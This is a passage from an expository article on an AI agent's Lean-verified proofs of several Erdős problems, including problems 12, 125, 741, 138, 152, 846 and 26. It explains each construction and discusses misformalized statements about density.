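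### Part (ii) and Behrend's spheres

The function f has only about $Y^{0.63}$ values below Y, so it can't produce sets with $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ elements for small ε. For part (ii), the agent replaced it with a denser construction by Felix Behrend.

The construction starts with points in a space of many dimensions whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to m. A straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, so no three points on the same sphere are equally spaced along a line. There are few possible spheres compared with the number of points, so at least one sphere contains a fairly large share of them. The agent took the points on such a sphere and read the coordinates of each as the digits of a number in base 2m + 1. Two digits add up to at most 2m, so adding two of these numbers again involves no carrying, and no three of them are equally spaced. A fixed leading digit keeps the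 numbers within a block close enough together that b + c is less than 3a.

Ignoring smaller factors, this gives $Y^{\alpha}$ numbers below Y, where α = log m / log(2m + 1). The exponent is about 0.76 for m = 10 and slowly approaches 1 as m grows. To guarantee $N^{0.9}$ elements, the agent's argument needs m to be a little over half a million.

The remainders work as before. The agent used $(k+10)^4$ dimensions for block k. The blocks then grow fast enough to make the product of the primes negligible, but consecutive blocks are close enough that each supplies enough elements until the next begins. So for every c > 0 there is a good set with at least $N^{1-c}$ elements up to every large N, and the constant that Erdős and Sárközy expected does not exist.

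This also settles part (i). With c = 1/4, the set has at least $N^{3/4}$ elements up to N, which outgrows any multiple of √N, so its nth element is smaller than n² for all large n, as Erdős had hoped. The agent proved (i) separately because *Formal Conjectures* lists the two parts as separate theorems.

### A shorter proof, mostly from 1970

Both proofs include an unnecessary step to rule out b + c = 2a. Since b and c are larger than a, their sum is always more than 2a. Inside a block it is also less than 3a, so it can't be a multiple of a. The proof therefore works without f or Behrend's spheres, which would matter only if b or c could be smaller than a. A block can contain every number in its range that has the right remainders. Lean accepted the longer proofs because the extra step is valid.

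Without that step, the set is very close to one in the 1970 paper. Erdős and Sárközy also used blocks, each running from some number y to 1.5y. They required every element of a block to leave remainder 1 on division by (2y′)!, where y′ is the start of the previous block. This factorial is a multiple of every earlier element, so no earlier element can divide the sum of two later ones. But the next block has to start beyond the factorial, which produces the enormous gaps. Giving each block its own prime has the same effect with a far smaller number.

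Tsoukalas and colleagues report that, after they shared the agent's solutions, someone noted that a minor adjustment to the 1970 construction answers both questions. One adjustment that works is to let block i consist of all numbers from $2^{i^3}$ to $1.1\times 2^{i^3}$ with the remainders in the table above. Block 1 is then empty, block 2 contains just 265 and 280, and block 3 has about 128,000 elements. The restriction on remainders shrinks block i by a factor of $V_i$, and the next block starts at a number $2^{3i^2+3i+1}$ times as large. Both factors grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of $2^{i^3}$, so for every ε > 0, the set has at least $N^{1-\varepsilon}$ elements up to N once N is large enough. This result is slightly better than the agent's because one set works for every ε, while the agent's argument needs a different set for each c.

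None of this helps with part (iii). In the simplified set, block i adds only about $0.1/V_i$ to the sum of the reciprocals, and 1/3 + 1/15 + 1/105 + ... converges very quickly. A good set with an infinite sum would need a way to separate its elements that excludes far fewer numbers. Tsoukalas and colleagues think this question is difficult. In August 2026 Adamczewski and Bloom still counted problem 12 as open, with two of its three parts settled.

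### Difficulty and neglect

Parts (i) and (ii) stayed open for 56 years, although mathematicians knew about them. Erdős returned to the first in the 1980s and 1990s. The guess behind the second also appears in the review of the 1970 paper in Zentralblatt MATH's *Publications of (and about) Paul Erdös*. Schoen, Baier, Elsholtz and Planitzer all published on the problem. Yet a proof fits into a paragraph, uses nothing more advanced than the Chinese Remainder Theorem, and starts from a construction in the paper that posed the questions.

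The most likely explanation is that people tried to improve the wrong example. The squares of primes were the natural place to start, since the number of them up to N was already close to √N at every scale. The block construction had served to show that the density theorem could not be strengthened in a certain way, and its gaps made it look useless for part (i). Erdős and Sárközy also expected the opposite answer to part (ii), which probably hindered progress.

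So I don't think the age of these questions, or even the number of papers about them, is good evidence that they were hard. Adamczewski and Bloom similarly say that even a famously difficult open problem may be solved by a small change to known methods that everyone had missed. It is also hard to tell in advance which problems are like this. The bound for finite sets comes from the same 1970 paper and sounds no harder, but Bedert's proof of it takes more than 40 pages.

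The agent still deserves credit for finding an approach that several specialists had missed. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped when he started his site that modern techniques would resolve many of the more obscure problems and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones. Part (iii) is probably the part of problem 12 that belongs to that core.

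## Erdős problems 125 and 741, on the density of sums

Problems 125 and 741 are about sumsets. The sumset A + B consists of all sums of one element of A and one element of B. Problem 125 and part (i) of problem 741 ask whether certain sumsets have "positive density", a phrase with several meanings in number theory. The agent first answered both questions under a meaning Erdős probably did not intend. For 741(i), the agent proved the opposite answer after the wording changed.

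### What "density" can mean

The natural density of a set of positive whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of numbers from 1 to N that are in the set. The even numbers have natural density 1/2, the multiples of 7 have density 1/7, and the primes have density 0.

Some sets have no natural density because the share never settles down. One example is the set of numbers with an odd number of digits, which contains 1 to 9, 100 to 999, 10,000 to 99,999 and so on:

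| Up to | Elements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 9 | 0.091 |
| 999 | 909 | 0.910 |
| 9,999 | 909 | 0.091 |
| 99,999 | 90,909 | 0.909 |

The share swings between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. The upper density is the largest value the share keeps coming back to, here 10/11, and the lower density is the smallest, here 1/11. Every set has an upper and a lower density, and it has a natural density exactly when the two are equal.

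"Positive density" can therefore mean that the natural density exists and is positive, that the lower density is positive, or only that the upper density is positive. Erdős did not always mean natural density. In the 1946 paper *The α+β Hypothesis and Related Problems*, Erdős and Niven defined "asymptotic density" as the lower limit of the share. They also mentioned a "less natural" definition, Schnirelmann density, which is the greatest lower bound of the share over all N. By that definition the even numbers have density 0, because their share is 0 at N = 1.

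### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

A Lean statement must use one definition of density. The agent first solved versions of 125 and 741(i) that used natural density, and the answer to both was no. Bloom then observed that Erdős had probably meant upper density in 741(i). The wording became "upper density" in 741(i) and "lower density" in 125, and the agent solved both problems again.

For problem 125, the answer stayed the same but the theorem became stronger. A set can fail to have a positive natural density just because its share of the integers up to n keeps fluctuating as n grows, as happens with the numbers that have an odd number of digits. A lower density of 0 means that this share repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0.

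The answer to 741(i) changed from no to yes. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 741*, the Lean file for the problem, now includes both the disproved literal version and the upper-density version. It also includes a lower-density version, with no proof credited, which matters if Erdős was still using his 1946 definition.

The proofs for natural density were correct, so checking them could not reveal the problem. The risk of proving the wrong statement grows with the number of problems tried. An error in a statement often makes it easier to prove or refute, so an agent that works through 353 statements will tend to solve the faulty ones first. When a prover suddenly settles an open problem, it therefore makes sense to start by rereading the statement. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run automatic provers on their whole collection and report that checking the results by hand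 mostly turns up misformalizations.

The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations, and they sort them by where the fault lies:

- In a translation error, the English statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version says something else.
- In an underspecified problem, the English statement is accurate but leaves out a detail that Lean needs.
- In a source error, the English statement itself is not what its author intended.

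At least 83% of the fixes were for translation errors, which are the easiest for a Lean expert to repair because the original text gives the correct meaning. The density problems look more like underspecified ones. The translators had followed the English wording literally, and to notice the mistake, a reader had to know something about how Erdős used the word "density".

Problem 978 had a similar history. It originally asked whether a polynomial f of degree k has infinitely many values f(n) that are not divisible by the (k − 2)th power of any prime. Several attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed more conditions. One is that no (k − 2)th power of a prime divides every value of f, since otherwise the answer is trivially no. The English version now includes these conditions.

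In another case, in 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove problem 124, a relative of 125, from its statement in the collection. The statement had an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof happened not to use it. Even so, Bloom worded his endorsement carefully in the chat archive of the Lean community (2025), calling it a correct proof of a problem that Erdős had asked "in at least one source".

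People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every new statement in the collection. More than a third of its entries are tests or basic facts about definitions, and these help expose faulty definitions. For instance, a test could confirm that the even numbers have density 1/2, but this would not have revealed the problem with 125 or 741(i), because the natural, upper and lower densities of the even numbers are all 1/2. Tsoukalas and colleagues also had experts compare the Lean statement with the original question after every solution.

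### Problem 125: digits 0 and 1 in two bases

Let A be the set of numbers that have only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and B the set of numbers that have only those digits in base 4:

- A = {0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27, ...}
- B = {0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64, ...}

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li asked in 1996 whether A + B has positive density. There was good reason to expect that it does. Below a million, A has 8,192 elements and B has 1,024, which gives more than eight million pairs whose sums could cover about a million numbers. In general, the number of pairs up to x grows roughly like $x^{1.13}$, faster than x.

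Hasler and Melfi (2024), in *On sums of distinct powers of 3 and 4*, proved that A + B has at least a constant times $x^{0.9777}$ elements up to x. This does not rule out density 0, since the primes have density 0 and are even more numerous for large x. According to a January 2026 copy of Bloom's entry on primereboot, they also showed that the lower density is at most 1015/1458 (about 0.70). The agent later proved that the lower density is 0.

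The proof uses gaps in A + B. Every number from 0 to 61 is in A + B, but 62 and 63 are not. The largest element of A below 3⁴ = 81 is 40, and the largest element of B below 4³ = 64 is 21, so their sums go no higher than 61, and the next sum is 64. Similarly, the largest element of A below 3⁵ = 243 is 121, and the largest element of B below 4⁴ = 256 is 85, which leaves a larger gap from 207 to 242.

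The elements of A below $3^k$ all lie in the lower half of that range, and the elements of B below $4^m$ all lie in the lower third. If $3^k$ and $4^m$ were both equal to some number M, the sums would reach only about 5/6 of the way to M, leaving a gap that would recur in every later stretch of length M. No power of 3 except 1 equals a power of 4, so the proof has to control the mismatch between $3^k$ and $4^m$.

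Choose exponents k and m with $3^k<4^m$, and write M for $3^k$. Cut the digits of a number a in A after the last k digits, and those of a number b in B after the last m:

$$
a=3^k a'+a'',\qquad b=4^m b'+b''.
$$

The front parts a′ and b′ are again in A and B. The back parts satisfy $a''\le(3^k-1)/2$ and $b''\le(4^m-1)/3$. Adding the two equations gives

$$
a+b=M(a'+b')+c,\qquad c=(4^m-3^k)\,b'+a''+b''.
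$$

So every element of A + B is M times a smaller element of A + B, plus a remainder c. The term with b′ comes from the mismatch between the powers.

Now look at the sums below $MN_0$, where $N_0$ is any starting scale. For these sums, a′ + b′ is less than $N_0$, so b′ is too, and c is at most

$$
C=(4^m-3^k)\,N_0+\frac{3^k-1}{2}+\frac{4^m-1}{3}.
$$

Each sum comes from one choice of a′ + b′ and one of at most C + 1 values of c. If D(N) is the share of the numbers below N that lie in A + B, then dividing the number of choices by $MN_0$ gives

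$$
D(MN_0)\le\frac{C+1}{M}\,D(N_0).
$$

If $4^m$ is the smaller power, the same argument works with A and B exchanged. The share falls whenever (C + 1)/M is less than 1.

With $N_0=1$, the pair 243 and 256 gives C = 13 + 121 + 85 = 219 and a factor of 220/243, or about 0.91. With $N_0=10$, the same pair fails because the mismatch of 13 counts ten times, so C = 130 + 121 + 85 = 336 and the factor is 337/243, or about 1.39. A larger starting scale needs a closer pair. The powers $3^{53}$ and $4^{42}$ differ by only 0.2%, and they give a factor of about 0.86 with $N_0=10$.

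A close enough pair always exists because the ratio of log 4 to log 3 is irrational, so by a theorem of Dirichlet there are powers of 3 and 4 whose quotient is as close to 1 as desired. (The sample run described earlier was on this problem, and the existence of such pairs was one of its new lemmas.) So for any scale, there is a larger one where the share is at most 0.99 times what it was. Repeating this step r times, each time starting from the new scale, brings the share down to at most $0.99^r$, which tends to 0, so the lower density is 0.

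The guaranteed decline is extremely slow. Starting from 10, the pair $3^{53}$ and $4^{42}$ leads to a scale of about $2\times10^{26}$. The next pair would have to agree to about 27 significant digits, and its exponents would be roughly 27 digits long. Numerical experiments could easily have missed such a slow decline.

As with problem 12(ii), the answer went against what Erdős expected. The 1996 paper had also made a more general conjecture, that the density is positive for other collections of bases that produce enough combinations. Melfi found a counterexample with the bases 3, 9 and 81, and suggested that the conjecture might hold if no two bases share a factor. Since 3 and 4 share no factor, this answer disproves that version too if "density" means lower density.

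The proof controls A + B only at specially chosen scales, so it doesn't determine the upper density. Either A + B has natural density 0, or the share of integers up to N that are in A + B exceeds some positive constant for infinitely many N, in which case A + B has no natural density. This question was still open in May 2026, but OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs in October could include an answer.

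### Problem 741(i): splitting a set in alternating blocks

Burr and Erdős asked two questions about splitting a set A into two parts, A₁ and A₂. Part (i), as amended, is whether every set A whose sumset A + A has positive upper density can be split so that A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ both have positive upper density. The agent proved that it can.

It cut the number line at rapidly growing points $M_0<M_1<M_2<\cdots$ and put the elements of A in successive intervals alternately into A₁ and A₂. For example, if A is the set of positive whole numbers, cutting at the powers of 10 puts the numbers with an odd number of digits in one part and those with an even number in the other. Each part has upper density 10/11. Their natural densities could not both be this large, because the natural densities of two disjoint sets add up to at most 1.

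The general proof has two cases. In the first, A itself has positive upper density, so for some c > 0 there are arbitrarily large N for which A has at least cN elements up to N. The agent chose each cut to be such an N, large enough that at most cN/4 elements of A come before the previous cut. At least 3cN/4 elements then lie between the two cuts, and they all belong to the same part. Successive stretches alternate between A₁ and A₂, so both parts have positive upper density. Their sumsets do too, because adding one fixed element of a part to all of that part gives a set with the same upper density.

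In the harder case, A has density 0 but A + A does not. For example, let A consist of 0 and every number whose nonzero digits are all in odd positions or all in even positions, counting from the right. Every whole number is a sum of two elements of A, as in 1,234 = 1,030 + 204. Yet A has only about 2,000 elements up to a million.

Here the agent counted sums instead of elements. Suppose that one cut is at K, the next is at N, and the elements of A between them go to A₁. Every element of A₂ up to N is then at most K. Any sum up to N that is in A + A but not in A₁ + A₁ must use one of these elements, so there are at most K + 1 choices for one summand. The other summand is an element of A up to N. Let c now be a share such that, for infinitely many N, A + A contains at least cN of the numbers up to N. Because A has density 0, the agent could choose such an N large enough that there are fewer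 than cN/4 possible pairs of summands. This leaves at least 3cN/4 sums in A₁ + A₁. The same argument applies to A₂ + A₂ at the next cut.

In the digit example, the cuts could be at 100 and a million. The elements up to 100 take part in at most 101 × 2,000 = 202,000 relevant sums, so at least 798,000 of the first million numbers are still sums of two elements of A₁.

### Problem 741(ii): one survivor in each forbidden zone

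The question in part (ii) is whether there is a basis A of order 2 such that, however A is split into A₁ and A₂, the sets A₁ + A₁ and A₂ + A₂ do not both have bounded gaps. A set is a basis of order 2 if every whole number is a sum of two of its elements, with 0 also allowed as a summand. A set has bounded gaps if there is a fixed limit on the distance from one element to the next. Erdős thought he could construct such a basis but "could never quite finish the proof", according to primereboot's *Problem #741*, a copy of Bloom's entry.

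The agent took all the positive whole numbers and removed a series of long intervals, leaving a single survivor in each. With $P_k=100^k$, the kth forbidden zone runs from $5.5P_k$ to $11P_k+k$ and its survivor is $10P_k$:

| k | Forbidden zone | Survivor | Sums that need the survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 to 1,101 | 1,000 | 1,100 and 1,101 |
| 2 | 55,000 to 110,002 | 100,000 | 110,000 to 110,002 |

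This set is a basis. A number outside the zones is itself plus 0. A number from 550 to 1,098 is the sum of two halves (equal or differing by 1) that both lie below the zone. The last three numbers in the zone are each the survivor plus a smaller member of the set: 1,099 = 1,000 + 99, 1,100 = 1,000 + 100, and 1,101 = 1,000 + 101. Later zones work the same way, and the halves of their numbers always lie above the previous zone.

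In their prose version, Tsoukalas and colleagues use the survivor for the whole "upper half" of a zone. This fails for 90,000, where the other summand would be negative, and for 100,600, where it would be 600, which is in the first zone. Splitting into halves works for both numbers, so this is a slip in the retelling and doesn't affect the theorem.

If 1,100 is a sum of two elements, the larger is at least 550 and at most 1,100, so it lies in the forbidden zone and must be 1,000. The same is true for 1,101. If 1,000 belongs to A₁, then A₂ + A₂ contains neither 1,100 nor 1,101. In the kth zone, whichever part lacks the survivor has a sumset that misses k + 1 consecutive numbers. At least one of the two parts lacks infinitely many survivors, so its sumset has arbitrarily long gaps.

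A small change to this set also shows why the answer to part (i) is no under natural density. If we include 0 in A and extend each zone to $12P_k$, keeping the same survivor, every whole number is still a sum of two elements, so A + A has natural density 1. But every sum that gives a number from $11P_k$ to $12P_k$ now uses the survivor. However A is split, one of the two sumsets misses this interval for infinitely many k. Across each missed interval, that sumset gains no elements, so its share falls by a twelfth. Because this happens infinitely often, the share can't converge to a positive limit. It can still keep returning to a positive value, so the example doesn't contradict the theorem for upper density.

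## Erdős problems 138, 152, 846 and 26

The other four statements the agent proved come from different areas of combinatorics and number theory. Problems 152 and 846 are main questions on Bloom's site. The results on 138 and 26 answer variants listed under those numbers, so the count of nine includes variants as well as main questions.

### Problem 138: colouring a few more numbers

Bartel van der Waerden proved that for every k there is a number N such that any colouring of the whole numbers from 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The smallest such N is called the van der Waerden number W(k). For example, the colouring RRBBRRBB of the numbers from 1 to 8 has no three equally spaced numbers of one colour, but every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 9 does, so W(3) = 9. The next value is W(4) = 35.

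In 1981 Erdős asked whether the difference W(k + 1) − W(k) tends to infinity. The agent proved that it does, because

$$
W(k+1)\ge W(k)+k.
$$

The proof starts with a colouring of the numbers from 1 to W(k) − 1 that has no k equally spaced numbers of one colour. Such a colouring exists by the definition of W(k). The proof then extends it to the next k numbers, one at a time. Each new number is red unless that would complete a set of k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, in which case it is blue.

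This can fail only at a number x for which both colours complete a progression. Then x − d, x − 2d, ..., x − kd are all red for some step d, and x − e, x − 2e, ..., x − ke are all blue for some step e. The original numbers contain no progression of k terms in one colour, so x − d and x − e, the largest terms of these two progressions, must be new. Since x is also one of the k new numbers, both steps are smaller than k. The number x − de is therefore in both progressions, e steps back from x in the red one and d steps back in the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

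For k = 3, if we start from RRBBRRBB, the rule colours 9, 10 and 11 red. The result, RRBBRRBBRRR, has no four equally spaced numbers of one colour, so W(4) ≥ 12, which is true but far below the actual value of 35. If we keep applying the rule, it makes 12, 13 and 14 blue and 15 red, but 16 can't be either colour, because red would complete 1, 6, 11, 16 and blue would complete 4, 8, 12, 16. The steps are 5 and 4, so the number that should cause the contradiction is 16 − 20, which is negative.

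The argument also works with one more number. A progression of k terms allows k steps back, so steps of size k cause no problem either, and the same proof gives W(k + 1) ≥ W(k) + k + 1. Equality holds for k = 1, since W(1) = 1 and W(2) = 3.

Tsoukalas and colleagues report a generalization that Bloom pointed out. Let W(k, l) be the smallest N for which every colouring of 1 to N has a red progression of k terms or a blue one of l terms. Then W(k + 1, l + 1) is at least W(k, l) plus the smaller of k and l. Bloom also asked what this kind of argument can prove with more than two colours. The argument still gives an increase of at least k, because two blocked colours already lead to the contradiction. Therefore, with three colours, at least two are always free, so a better bound may be provable.

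### The main question behind problem 138

Applying the inequality repeatedly from W(3) = 9 gives only quadratic growth, for example W(12) ≥ 72. In 1968, Elwyn Berlekamp had proved the much stronger bound W(p + 1) ≥ p·2ᵖ for every prime p, which gives W(12) ≥ 22,528. Exponential growth forces the differences to be large on average, but it still allows W(k + 1) to be barely larger than W(k) for some k. The agent's theorem rules that out.

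Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 138*, the Lean file for the problem, contains three further questions by Erdős. Do the kth root of W(k), the ratio W(k + 1)/W(k), and W(k)/2ᵏ tend to infinity? Berlekamp's bound makes the last quantity at least (k − 1)/2 whenever k − 1 is prime, but not for other k. The new inequality is too weak to help with any of the three. (The comment beside Berlekamp's bound in the file has a misprint, with p to the power 2ᵖ in place of p·2ᵖ. That would make W(3) at least 16. The Lean code has the correct formula.)

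The question about the kth root is the main one, and Erdős offered $500 for an answer. It asks whether W(k) eventually outgrows every exponential function of k. Erdős guessed that it does and expected a proof to be very difficult. Others conjectured that the kth root tends to 2. The best upper bound, by Tim Gowers, is

$$
W(k)\le 2^{2^{2^{2^{2^{k+9}}}}},
$$

so the known bounds leave almost everything open.

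*Three-color van der Waerden numbers grow super-exponentially* (Fox and Hunter, June 2026) answered the corresponding question for three or more colours. Fox and Hunter proved that, for large k, the first $2^{k(\log^* k)/4}$ numbers can be coloured with three colours so that no k equally spaced numbers all have the same colour. Here log\* k is the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from k, to reach 1 or less. It tends to infinity, but so slowly that the bound exceeds 2ᵏ only when k has more than 1.6 million digits.

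Their construction gives one colour to a very dense set without long progressions and colours the remaining numbers at random with the other two. It does not work with two colours, and the $500 question was still open when they wrote the paper. Fox and Hunter state that people found all the mathematics in it and that they used ChatGPT only for copy-editing.

### Problem 152: sums without neighbours

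A Sidon set is a set of numbers in which every pair of elements, including an element paired with itself, has a different sum. An example is {1, 2, 5, 7}, whose ten sums are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 14. The last two are isolated, meaning that neither neighboring number is also a sum. Problem 152 asks whether the number of isolated sums must grow without limit as the Sidon set gets larger.

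If the elements are far apart, nearly every sum is isolated, so the difficulty is with dense Sidon sets. Erdős, Sárközy and Sós (1995), in *On Sum Sets of Sidon Sets, II*, showed that the sums of a Sidon set chosen from the numbers up to N can include about $N^{1/3}$ consecutive numbers, but not as many as a large multiple of √N. Ruzsa (1996), in *Sumsets of Sidon sets*, credits them with also showing that the sums leave gaps longer than a multiple of log N. Neither result guarantees an isolated sum, because the sums between the gaps could always come in runs of two or more.

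The agent proved that a Sidon set with n elements has at least

$$
\frac{n^2-100n-16}{16}
$$

isolated sums. For n = 200 this is 1,249, out of 20,100 sums. For n up to 100 the formula is negative and says nothing, and at n = 101 it guarantees six. As n grows, the guaranteed share of isolated sums approaches one in eight.

The proof compares the set S of sums with the set D of differences a − b. In a Sidon set all the differences are distinct too, except that 0 occurs n times. So S has about n²/2 elements and D has about n².

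Each pair of neighbouring sums in S usually gives four pairs of neighbouring differences in D. In the example, 7 = 2 + 5 and 8 = 1 + 7 are neighbouring sums, so 2 + 5 + 1 = 1 + 7. Rearranging this gives the neighbouring differences 2 − 1 = 1 and 7 − 5 = 2. Writing the summands in the other orders gives three more pairs: 4 and 5, −5 and −4, and −2 and −1. Conversely, two neighbouring differences determine one such equation, so D has about four times as many neighbouring pairs as S. The error is at most a constant times n and comes from the difference 0 and from sums such as 5 + 5, which have only one order. The same estimate holds for pairs at distance 2 or 3.

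### Why neighbouring pairs alone are not enough

If no sum were isolated, S would have at least about n²/4 neighbouring pairs, and D would have at least about n² such pairs. D has about n² elements, so it can have at most about n² neighbouring pairs. The two bounds are too close to give a contradiction, so the proof needs more information.

In the borderline case, D would be almost an unbroken interval, and S would consist almost entirely of separate pairs of neighbours. Nearly every element of an interval has a partner at distance 2, so D would have about n² such pairs and S about n²/4. S can have that many only if its consecutive pairs are separated by a single missing number, as in 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8. But then nearly every element of S has a partner at distance 3, which gives about n²/2 pairs at that distance. D can have only half as many, so the borderline case is impossible.

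The agent's proof makes this quantitative with three facts about any finite set X of whole numbers. Let $N_k$ be the number of pairs in X at distance k, I the number of isolated elements, and V the number of elements with neighbours on both sides. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
I+2N_1&=|X|+V,\\
4N_1+N_3&\le 3|X|+2N_2,\\
2N_2&\le N_3+2V+2I.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first comes from grouping the elements by how many neighbours they have. For the ten sums of {1, 2, 5, 7}, it becomes 2 + 12 = 10 + 4. The second follows from checking every way that four consecutive positions can be filled or empty. For the third, suppose two elements are at distance 2. If the number between them is in X, it has neighbours on both sides. If it is missing, each element is either isolated or has a neighbour on the side away from the missing number, and that neighbour is at distance 3 from the other element.

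Apply the second fact to D and use the four-to-one rule to express the pairs in terms of S. Then apply the third fact to S. Leaving out the terms proportional to n, this gives

$$
16N_1+4N_3\le 3|D|+8N_2\le 3|D|+4N_3+8V+8I,
$$

where all the letters except D now refer to S. The terms with $N_3$ cancel. By the first fact, $16N_1$ equals 8|S| + 8V − 8I, so the terms with V cancel as well. What remains is 16I ≥ 8|S| − 3|D|, and the right-hand side is about 4n² − 3n² = n². The omitted terms add up to the 100n in the theorem, plus a small constant.

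Bloom's entry for the problem also mentioned a stronger possibility, that the number of isolated sums might be at least a fixed multiple of n², and Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 152* records a Lean proof of that version too. It is hard to know how much anyone had worked on the problem before. As of December 2025, no visitor to Bloom's site had marked it as a favourite, as difficult or as tractable, and it had no Lean statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues took their 353 statements from the collection as it stood in early February 2026, so the agent tried this one within about two months of its translation into Lean.

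The proof does not determine the best possible multiple of n². Google DeepMind lists a similar question about infinite Sidon sets as still to be formalized. In an infinite set, later elements can create a sum right next to a previously isolated one. Problem 153, the neighbouring entry, is whether the average squared gap between consecutive sums must tend to infinity. Isolated sums do not answer this, because they show only that many gaps are at least 2.

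### Problem 846: triangles that become lines

Suppose that, for some fixed ε > 0, any n points of an infinite set in the plane include at least εn with no three on a line. Erdős, Jaroslav Nešetřil and Vojtěch Rödl asked whether the whole set must then be a union of finitely many sets that each have no three points on a line. The converse is easy, because if r such sets cover all the points, one of them contains at least n/r of any n points.

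The agent proved that the answer is no. It took an infinite sequence of numbers and turned every pair of them, a and b, into the point

$$
(a+b,\; a^2+ab+b^2).
$$

Any three numbers a, b and c give three pairs, and the three resulting points lie on a line with slope a + b + c. For example, 1, 2 and 3 give the points (3, 7), (4, 13) and (5, 19), which lie on the line y = 6x − 11.

The second coordinate, a² + ab + b², puts the three points for the pairs from a, b and c on one line. The points for the pairs a, b and b, c differ by c − a in the first coordinate. The a² + b² part of the second coordinate contributes a + c to the slope between them, and the ab part contributes b, so the slope is a + b + c. This sum is symmetric in a, b and c, so the slope is the same between any two of the three points. With either part alone, the three slopes would differ.

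The numbers can be treated as the vertices of a graph in which every two vertices are joined by an edge. Each edge corresponds to a point, and each triangle to three points on a line. The construction also requires that three edges which do not form a triangle never give three points on a line. This fails for the sequence 1, 2, 3, ..., where the pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 all have the sum 7 and so give three points on a vertical line. The agent avoided such coincidences by using the sequence $x_n=100^{4^n}$. Three points lie on a line exactly when a certain polynomial in the x's equals 0. Because these numbers grow so fast, the leading term in the largest of them outweighs the rest of the polynomial, which is therefore 0 only if the edges form a triangle.

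The rest follows from two well-known facts about graphs. The first is that any graph with n edges has a set of at least n/2 edges that contains no triangle. If we put each vertex into one of two teams at random, each edge joins different teams with probability 1/2, so some division has at least n/2 edges between the teams. Those edges contain no triangle, since two of a triangle's three corners would be on the same team. Any n of the points correspond to n edges, so at least n/2 of those points have no three on a line, and the set has the required property with ε = 1/2.

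The second fact is Ramsey's theorem. If finitely many sets with no three points on a line covered all the points, we could give each edge the colour of a set containing its point. By Ramsey's theorem, some triangle would have three edges of the same colour. One set would then contain all three of its points, which lie on a line, and this is a contradiction. Two sets cannot cover the 15 points given by six of the numbers, and three sets cannot cover the points given by 17.

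### The same construction at OpenAI, and an earlier theorem

*On infinite sets with no 3 on a line* (Putterman, Sawhney and Valiant, February 2026) gives a proof with the same formula for the points. An internal OpenAI model had found this proof independently. It uses algebraically independent numbers, which satisfy no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, instead of the fast-growing sequence, but is otherwise almost identical. The agreement is less surprising than it looks because, if the first coordinate is a + b and the second is a symmetric quadratic polynomial, then a² + ab + b² is the only choice that works, apart from rescaling it and adding a constant or a multiple of a + b.

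Putterman and colleagues sent their proof to Rödl, one of the three people who posed the question. He replied that the result also follows from a theorem in a paper he had co-written, Reiher, Rödl and Sales (2023), *Colouring versus density in integers and Hales-Jewett cubes*. The argument uses a grid in many dimensions whose only coordinates are 1, 2 and 3. If three points of this grid lie on a line, every coordinate that changes along it must run through 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, so the points are equally spaced. A theorem about equally spaced points in the grid therefore also applies to points on a line, and a projection in a general direction carries the example into the plane. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention both the OpenAI proof and the earlier theorem.

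Solving Problem 846 is therefore weak evidence about whether the agent can answer questions that cannot be answered from the literature. The new proof is still valuable because it is far shorter and avoids the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a deep result that the earlier route requires.

It also gives a better bound for a finite version of the question, which Putterman and colleagues left open. In this version, there are k points, and half of any selection of them can always be chosen with no three on a line. The problem is to find how many sets with no three points on a line are needed to cover all k points. Repeatedly choosing half of the remaining points covers them with about log₂ k sets, or about 20 for a million points. The new construction shows that some arrangements need at least a constant times log k/log log k sets, so the number needed in the worst case lies between these two bounds.

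### Problem 26: multiples of a shifted set

The last result concerns sets A of whole numbers for which the sum of 1/a over all elements a is infinite. Here 1/a is the fraction of whole numbers that are multiples of a. Even when these fractions have an infinite sum, many numbers may not be multiples of any element of A. For example, if A is the set of even numbers, no odd number is a multiple of an element. But adding 1 to each element gives 3, 5, 7 and so on, and every number except the powers of 2 is a multiple of one of these. Erdős asked whether, for every such A, there is a k ≥ 1 such that almost every whole number is a multiple of a + k for some a in A.

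Imre Ruzsa had already found a simple counterexample. It uses the Chinese Remainder Theorem to choose the elements a so that, for every k, all but finitely many of the numbers a + k are divisible by one prime that depends on k. The multiples of those numbers are all multiples of that prime, and the multiples of the finitely many exceptions cannot cover all the other whole numbers, so a positive share is left out for each k. But the number of exceptions can grow with k, so this argument does not rule out the share left out shrinking towards 0.

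The variant asks whether the share left out can at least be made as small as we like by choosing k well. Tsoukalas and colleagues note that Erdős did not pose it, and the Lean file's name links it to the number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum. The agent proved that the answer is no by building a set A with an infinite sum of reciprocals such that, for every k ≥ 1, the multiples of the shifted elements have upper density below 3/4. The preprint's summary table omits the word "multiples", without which the claim would be trivial. The primes, for instance, have an infinite sum of reciprocals, and every shift of them has density 0.

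The agent built A from blocks, as it did for problem 12. Let $q_1,q_2,q_3,\ldots$ be an increasing list of primes that starts at 29. If J elements come before a block, every element of the block is congruent to −k modulo $q_k$ for all k from 1 to 10J, so adding k to it gives a multiple of $q_k$. Each block is just long enough for the reciprocals of its elements to add up to between 0.1 and 0.2, so the sum over infinitely many blocks is infinite.

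For a given k, there is one critical block, the last one for which 10J is at most k. The proof bounds the multiples from three parts of A separately:

| Elements | Reason for the bound | Density of multiples |
|---|---|---|
| Before the critical block | At most k/10 elements, each larger than k after the shift | at most 0.1 |
| In the critical block | The reciprocals add up to at most 0.2, and the shift makes them smaller | at most 0.2 |
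| After the critical block | Every shifted element is a multiple of $q_k$ | at most 1/29 |

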